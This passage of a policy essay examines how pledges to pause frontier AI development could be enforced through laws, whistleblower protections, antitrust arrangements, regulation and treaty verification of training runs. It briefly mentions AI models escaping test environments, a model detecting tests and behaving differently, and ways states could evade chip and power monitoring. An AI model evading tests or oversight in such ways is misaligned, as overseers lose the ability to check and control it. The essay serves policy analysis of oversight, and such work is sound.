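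The next request to Trump and Xi could build on what they have already accepted. Diplomats could ask for a written list of the military actions that need a person's approval and of the incidents each side must report, including any in which a developer loses control of its own agents. A harder request would be for both countries to delay training runs above an agreed size for the same three months. Each leader would have to give something up, and their responses would show whether Xi's concern about human control extends to slowing AI development and whether Trump would accept a limit that also binds China.

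Private citizens can work on such a text before either government wants it. Velikhov and von Hippel had their instruments running in Kazakhstan two years before their governments agreed to measure each other's tests. Chinese and American researchers could write the list of incidents together and give it to advisers in both capitals before the next summit. Each leader would then receive it from scientists in his own country rather than as a demand from his rival.

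## Laws, funding and protections that make a promise to stop hold

Paul Berg's promise not to clone a tumour virus in bacteria covered only his own laboratory, and only for as long as he chose to keep it. By 1976, a funding rule restricted that kind of experiment at almost every American university. Promises to stop AI work will need similar support from laws, budgets, contracts, protections and inspection rights that still apply when the person who made the promise changes jobs or changes their mind.

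### From a scientists' request to a rule

When Leo Szilard asked physicists to withhold their uranium results, he had to persuade them one at a time. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a more regular system, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to run it. Journal editors sent papers on uranium fission to the committee, which advised whether to hold them back. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so its authors could still claim to have been first. This removed much of the risk that Frédéric Joliot-Curie would have faced by staying silent.

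The committee had no legal power, but it worked because a few editors controlled publication and they cooperated. *Physical Review* received a paper on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941 and published it in 1946. But the committee slowed only publication, while the government was speeding up the research. The silence also alerted Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. A similar committee for AI would have less to control, because researchers can post papers online without an editor and companies already keep many of their methods secret.

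Biologists went further and restricted the experiments themselves. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write guidelines.

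Scientists seem to have kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. Lawyers warned them that they could face ruinous lawsuits if a laboratory worker fell ill. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier work, and that the most dangerous ones should not be done. The NIH turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976.

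A university that broke the guidelines risked losing its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding. As evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe, the NIH relaxed the rules, which probably made them easier to accept.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, such as Genentech, which Boyer had helped to found that April. Congress considered several bills to cover industry and passed none, though most companies said they would comply voluntarily. But in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for all researchers in the city, including those at private companies.

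A later funding rule had the same gap. In 2012, 39 influenza researchers paused experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, another group of scientists asked for limits on creating dangerous new viruses. That October the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals.

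The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. The other eleven were stopped for up to three years. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a review for such proposals. The government could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind and told officials to find a way to limit research that received no federal money.

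NIH staff also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 they concluded that it did not apply to a bat coronavirus grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan. They told EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Even a funder with every power it needs can fail to enforce a limit if it relies on researchers to report when they have passed it.

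Rules on public funding would not cover most frontier AI, because private investors pay for it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Governments have some leverage as customers, but the US defence department used it in February to demand fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models.

### What lets one engineer refuse

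In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and points out that ordinary whistleblower law would have helped him little. That law protects people who report that an employer is breaking the law, and building a dangerous AI system may be legal.

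California tried to close this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must give the same employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

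SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. The law protects reporting a danger to the authorities, which is different from posting about it online or declining to work on it. California also protects workers who refuse to break the law, but that protection doesn't cover an engineer who refuses to start a lawful training run.

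Congress has been considering a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role, who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let outsiders steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The bill offers no reward for reporting, and it too would protect disclosure rather than refusal.

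Securities law may now help some AI staff. Since Anthropic became a listed company, federal law has protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants a share of large penalties, and it forbids contracts that stop people contacting it. An employee who reported that Anthropic had lied to investors about a training delay would therefore have more protection than one who reported only that the delay was too short.

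Even under a good law, the employee must show why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier for employees to win, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

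No whistleblower law replaces pay that an employee has not yet earned, such as the shares Coxon gave up, and a company can make leaving more expensive by making shares vest later. A new job can make up for some of the loss. California makes it easier to take one by refusing to enforce most contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor, although this also helps capabilities researchers move to rivals.

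The best evidence that alternative work can keep scientists out of dangerous projects comes from Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they funded civilian research for them. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

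The survey recorded what scientists said they would consider, not how many went. Grant winners may also have differed from other scientists. For example, those with Western friends and good English could have been both more likely to win a grant and less interested in moving to North Korea. Ball and Gerber adjusted for several such differences, but they could not assign grants at random. Still, the result fits Joseph Rotblat's account of colleagues who feared for their careers.

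The same approach would cost far more in AI. Russian scientists earned so little in the 1990s that a modest grant could change their lives, while a frontier developer can pay a researcher many times what a nonprofit can. A fund might do better to support a few people for the months between resigning and finding safety work than to try matching developers' salaries.

### Agreeing to slow down without breaking the law

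A company that wants to wait needs its rivals to wait too, but simply agreeing with them to do so may break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long treated an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the clearest examples. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the outcome would depend largely on how a court classified the agreement. If its only purpose was to restrict output, it would be illegal however good the reason. If it was part of a genuine joint project, the court would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

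Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than it may seem. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the society could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down together would be making much the same argument about competing on speed. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore advises that it is much safer legally for companies to promise to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

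On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can collect three times the damage suffered.

Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver.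 Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

OpenAI can be right that nobody needs permission to talk about safety even if Amodei is right that an agreed delay would require it. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. That reasoning probably covers warnings about a model that has escaped its test environment, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* casts doubt on whether it covers an agreement on when to train or release models.

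Companies could ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. But the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can withdraw it. Lent and Schwartz (2026) note in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that in July the department invited companies to apply for letters, and less than a month later it withdrew a 1987 letter.

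The Defense Production Act is another possible route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits for actions taken under those agreements. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether a delay in training AI models would qualify, and the president would have to want the delay.

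A law that imposes the same delay on every developer avoids the problem, because companies that obey it have not agreed on anything with one another. It would also spare chief executives from guessing what their rivals will do.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines such a law for the United States. He had already called for mandatory tests in June (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), but the new outline covers more of what happens inside a company before release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the fullest account of the outline.

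Under the first principle, a developer would assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. This would warn outsiders before the model exists. But a company can write a reassuring report without changing its plans. Mowshowitz (thezvi) supports independent audits of these reports but doubts that a legal definition could stop a determined company from gaming them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy.

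The second principle is the one that could make a company stop. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release, its use inside the company, or further training. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had also asked for one after the government's order in June.

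Testers would need money and staff to match the companies they examine. A draft bill from June would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic raised about 800 times that amount in its listing.

The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, like the outsiders who already work inside Anthropic. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that these evaluators could work for the government or for licensed private organisations. They could notice that a supposedly paused training run was continuing, which a test of the finished model might never reveal.

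Amodei's model is banking, where government supervisors work closely with the largest banks. But access is not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. An AI evaluator who finds a dangerous run would need to be able to call an official who can stop it that day.

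The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. The regulator could extend the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

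The time gained depends on how much faster the new model makes research. During a wait of W days, the company keeps working at its old speed, so the loss is

delay = W × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

Suppose a new model would raise a company's research speed from twice to three times what people could manage alone. A 90-day wait would set the company back 30 days, a 60-day wait 20 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily about five. If the new model sped up research by only 10%, a 90-day wait would set the company back about eight days, compared with 81 days if it sped up research tenfold. The rule would therefore have little effect in ordinary times and the most effect when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development.

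However, the delay could never be longer than the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objects that the proposal would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The calculation supports him unless the regulator uses its power to extend the wait. A company could also try to avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each new model with the one in use 90 days earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

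The fifth principle would slow the whole industry. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, with a regulator setting the levels, because it would let a careful company continue, while a limit on computing power would slow every company, careful or not. But officials can count chips much more easily than they can measure ability. Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Business Standard that nobody can enforce such thresholds until there are ways to measure ability, and that Amodei concedes these are still in development. Congress could limit computing power temporarily until they are ready.

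Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection is strongest for the most capable future models. Testing can catch a model that openly helps to build a weapon, but a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it.

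### Whether the rules would favour large companies

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about the antitrust waiver. Safety rules could favor large developers because the same expense takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing, audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10% for one with $500 million.

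A law can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. But an exempt company could eventually train a dangerous model if computing becomes cheaper.

In another reply, summarised by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, while AI companies are asking for rules openly, before a public that distrusts them. That makes it harder for them to get rules that serve only themselves, but the details of a bill are still worked out in private.

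Anthropic's own lobbying shows why the details of a law matter. In October, a draft bill it had promoted in Congress leaked. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. One of Anthropic's senior lobbyists then promised to revise it. In his essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they have followed the rules.

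Bullock agrees with much of the essay but expects Anthropic to oppose strong laws in practice. He suggests drafting the legislation Amodei describes and publicly asking Anthropic whether it would support the bill. Its answer would be more informative than an argument about motives. A rule that lets officials halt a dangerous training run at Anthropic could be worth having even if the company also hopes the rule will hinder its rivals.

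### Who has the power to stop the work

Most existing AI laws require companies to publish plans, report incidents or pay fines. These requirements can help a chief executive who already wants to stop and can expose one who breaks a promise, but a company that has filed every report can still lawfully start its next training run.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers | Maximum fine | Can officials stop a release? | Can they stop training? |
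|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; EU officials have been able to enforce it against general-purpose models since August | Assess and reduce major risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | No express power |
| California SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No | No |
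| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No | No |

The European Commission has the strongest of these powers. It can tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine one that refuses. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which is large enough for a board to take seriously. But the developer could keep training in Texas and sell the model outside Europe.

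New York nearly adopted a similar rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, negotiated with the governor, dropped this ban and followed California's approach.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. In June, a frontier developer proposed writing the Illinois, California and New York laws into federal law and then stopping states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The developer probably would not have proposed this if it thought any of the three laws threatened its training runs.

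The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would similarly require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is trying to bring it to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes no power in the bill to block a model. A related provision would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. If Congress passed both as described, states could not add a power to stop training during those years, and the federal government would not gain one.

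In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The bill goes much further than Amodei wants. It is the only one of these measures that would itself stop the work, and it has the least chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

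Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Democrats pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate on AI safety. If she is right, they will probably be most willing to support reports and audits, which developers already accept. Campaigners who want a promise to stop to be kept can check whether each new draft names an official who can order a training run to end, and how quickly that official can act.

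## Checking between states that the work has stopped

An American law could let an official end any training run in the United States, but Xi Jinping would not know whether the official had used it. American leaders would have the same doubt about an order from Xi. If both countries are to halt, each needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

### Why a leader who fears AI may still refuse

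*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a state stops alone, it weakens its own AI industry and still faces any dangerous system its rival builds.

In the assurance game described earlier, even a president who fears AI would race if the rival were only 60% likely to stop, because the average payoff would be 2.6 for racing and 2.4 for stopping.

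Now suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time, early enough for the president to resume work. In those cases the president would get 2, the value when both race, instead of 0 for stopping alone. Stopping is then worth 2.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 2, or about 3.0, so the president should stop, despite trusting the rival no more than before. With these numbers, any chance of early detection above 25% would make stopping the better choice.

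Inspection also requires each side to let its rival look at valuable projects. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead of China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. To address this worry, Baker and colleagues propose secured computers that would examine a model on site and release only a small amount of information, such as whether it had passed a test.

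Inspectors have to confirm four things: that declared data centres did the work their owners reported, that the rules allowed this work, that the same data centres did nothing else, and that no undeclared ones exist. A government that wants to cheat will choose the part where it is least likely to be caught, so a 90% chance of finding a secret data centre helps little if the chance of noticing secret work in a declared one is only 20%.

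### What one large training run looks like from outside

Suppose the two countries agree not to start any training run of 5 × 10^26 operations or more, which is five times the size at which California's SB 53 applies. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, but chips wait for data during much of a run, so assume they average 40% of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.

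operations per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 3.456 × 10^21

chips needed = (5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.456 × 10^21) ≈ 145,000

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. At 2025 prices of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost about $4.5 billion. A developer could halve the chips and power by spreading the run over 200 days, but would still need a large building, a large power supply and a multibillion-dollar chip order, all of which outsiders can look for.

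Smaller runs are much easier to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth of the example. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The table applies the same assumptions about speed and power to sites of different sizes, and its last column gives the paper's estimates of how easily others could find each site.

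| Chips at the site | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145,000 | 200 MW | 5 hours | 100 days | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 40 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 290 days | 400 years | With difficulty |

A secret site with 1,000 chips would take 40 years to complete the example run, but it could exceed the draft treaty's limit within a month. A lower limit prevents more of the dangerous work, but it requires governments to detect much smaller sites.

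A developer could also split the example run across 15 sites with fewer than 10,000 chips each. This is harder than training in one place because the chips constantly exchange data, but the methods are improving.

Better algorithms also make a fixed limit less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match the example model with about 16,000 chips after two years and 1,800 after four. The small experiments that lead to better algorithms may need only a few chips, so outsiders would probably not notice them.

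Companies could also keep doing research with the models they already have. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption now looks out of date, because METR estimates that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model is designing its successor or answering customers' questions.

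### Chip records, satellites and inspectors

Chip records are a good place to start because few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier and governments would report where the chips are. The draft treaty would give countries 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, and move it to a declared site. Countries would then have to update the register at least every 90 days.

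Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the country moves only 1,000, the chance falls to 26%.

Inspectors who sample chips from a register cannot find chips that were never on it. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and nobody has a complete record of where they are. China also makes some of its own chips. Governments could start recording new chips fairly soon, but tracing the old ones would need help from sellers, police and intelligence agencies.

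Satellites can already photograph large data centres and detect the heat they give off, and electricity records can help to locate them. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, and factories use a lot of electricity too. A government could also put a data centre underground or inside another kind of building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. Hiding a site is still risky, because it usually involves more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

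Inspectors can enter data centers and count the chips, and arms control offers plenty of experience with such inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds of them in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch sites between visits.

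Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A day is too little time to remove 145,000 chips but may be enough to delete a model. The bigger weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would at least be a warning, and Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate.

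### Checking what the chips are doing

The simplest way to check a chip is to switch it off and make sure it stays off. The draft treaty would require this wherever inspectors could not otherwise tell what the chips were doing. Switching chips off would work today, but people would lose the AI services those chips provide.

Another method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so inspectors could replace fast cables with slow ones and let the site keep serving customers. The hardwired pause proposed in October 2026 would build a similar restriction into new chips. Both would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow connections.

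Baker and colleagues want inspectors to see more of what the chips are computing. Some AI chips already have security features that could help them produce a signed record of their work, but these features may not withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of a certified Intel component. The United States and China would also have to trust records from each other's chips.

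Separate devices could avoid some of this difficulty by recording the data that passes between chips or the power they use. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the reported work on computers they trust and check whether the results match. If the reported work should use 150 megawatts but the site draws 200, they would ask what the other 50 are for.

Small errors in these measurements leave room to cheat. If inspectors can estimate the activity of 145,000 chips only to within 5%, a developer could secretly use about 7,000 of them and exceed the draft treaty's limit in roughly four days. The measurements would therefore be much more useful for enforcing the larger limit in the example.

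None of the more detailed checks is ready to use against a government that is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues say both the built-in features and the separate devices need substantial development and testing. Scher and colleagues expect reliable features inside chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors could verify the complete shutdown of a data centre much more easily than a halt that lets it keep running old models.

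### People who might talk

Governments can already use informants, interviews and spies. A defector exposed Biopreparat more than a decade after the Soviet Union began breaking the biological weapons treaty, which shows both how valuable one insider can be and how long a government may have to wait for one.

Investigators have more people to ask when a project is large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for a version of Gemini. If each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 94%. With a team of 30, it is 26%. A government could choose the 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely, which would reduce the chance further.

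The draft treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in both countries. It would also place auditors in some high-risk organisations, much like the evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. But as AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer potential informants.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in chips, devices that record data traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, informants, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and together they are much harder to evade. Three methods that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance if they failed independently. In practice, some failures would coincide. For example, a small, loyal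 team is likely to defeat both informants and interviews.

The six layers cover work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they would suit the example run better than the smaller runs the draft treaty bans. Governments could put only the human layers in place quickly.

### A treaty, chip controls or the threat of sabotage

Catching a violation helps only if somebody stops it. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China do this. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If the executive council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the equipment. The halt might last for decades, until scientists had a good record of making advanced AI safe.

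The draft treaty's most vulnerable part is its ban on some research. Without the ban, better algorithms would soon let developers build dangerous models below the limit on computing power. But a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research, so governments would have to watch scientists closely and might still miss a secret team.

Scher and colleagues reply that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, and that most researchers want a legal job and a normal life. They also argue that this monitoring is less dangerous than leaving superintelligence to the ten or fewer people who might control it. Their reply works well for companies, which need to hire and raise money openly. It is weaker for a military laboratory whose own government wants the research done, though secrecy would probably slow the laboratory down.

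The treaty would also require the United States to give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is currently willing to sign. They therefore suggest that the governments start by exchanging information and add restrictions later.

To slow China's AI development, the United States already requires companies to get a licence before selling certain chips abroad. These export controls could help an agreement by keeping China further behind, which makes a pause easier for an American president to accept. Washington could also offer to relax them in return for inspections. The draft treaty also uses access to chips as an incentive. Its members could buy chips from one another but normally could not sell them to countries outside the treaty.

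The main objection is that the controls make chips harder to track. They give China a stronger reason to build its own factories, where foreign companies keep no records, and they encourage smugglers, whose chips are not registered. They also give Xi more reason to distrust American talk of safety. Supporters can reply that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, and that lifting them without conditions would give China more chips without bringing in inspectors.

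There is little direct evidence on how chip controls affect China's willingness to accept inspections, but the effect probably depends on whether China can do anything to get the controls lifted. Controls with no stated end give Beijing no reason to admit inspectors. Washington could instead offer access to chips in data centres that both countries inspect. Renting the chips would be safer than selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but Washington would first have to loosen its November limits on rented chips.

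A third proposal relies on fear instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly damage a training run or, in an extreme case, attack the data centre. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

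*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which states could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a model and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. If the threat of sabotage worked, no state would have to carry it out.

But nobody knows which training run would provoke an attack. A government might bomb a harmless project by mistake, or attack a dangerous one and start a war between nuclear powers. It might also hold back, as the United States did in the early 1960s after seriously considering crippling China's nuclear programme. China tested a bomb in 1964.

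Hendrycks and colleagues reply that frightened states may turn to sabotage whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to make the danger predictable. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside. These measures would reduce the risk of a mistake, but they would also require some of the openness that a treaty would, which undercuts the idea that deterrence can work without cooperation.

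Sabotage is most plausible as a threat against a huge, visible project like the one in the example. It would do little to stop a small team improving algorithms, because a rival cannot attack a project it has not found. The draft treaty also allows force, but only after the accused country has had a chance to explain itself and admit inspectors, which makes the treaty safer than sabotage.

### Signs that a promised halt is empty

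Before any inspector arrives, the wording of a promise and a government's conduct can show how easily it could continue the work.

| Warning sign | How the work could continue | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | Officials describe a large run as "testing" or "maintenance" | A limit in operations that also covers further training of old models |
| No inspection | A company stops announcing its runs but keeps doing them | A list of sites and a date for the first visit |
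| Exempt military work | Staff and chips move to a defence ministry's data centre | Chip counts and power readings from military sites |
| Renamed projects | The same team continues under a new name | Records that follow people and chips, whatever the project is called |
| Continued chip purchases | The country prepares a secret run or a quick restart | Delivery records and a reason for each large order |

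The November understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions already shows the first two signs, because it doesn't define "major" actions and provides no way to check compliance. The draft treaty deals with vague terms by setting a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. It also treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer could not get around the limits by claiming a different purpose.

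Some of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A country may buy more chips because more people are using its existing models. An order for the fast connections that link tens of thousands of chips would be more suspicious, because training needs them more than running existing models does. Armies have real secrets to protect, and the draft treaty would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites. But if a country exempts its military sites altogether, it can move any forbidden project there.

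Renaming is harder to spot from documents alone. An AI company could claim a medical purpose, as Biopreparat did, by describing a general-purpose model as a drug-discovery tool. Inspectors could ask to see the training data and compare the staff list with that of the project that supposedly ended.

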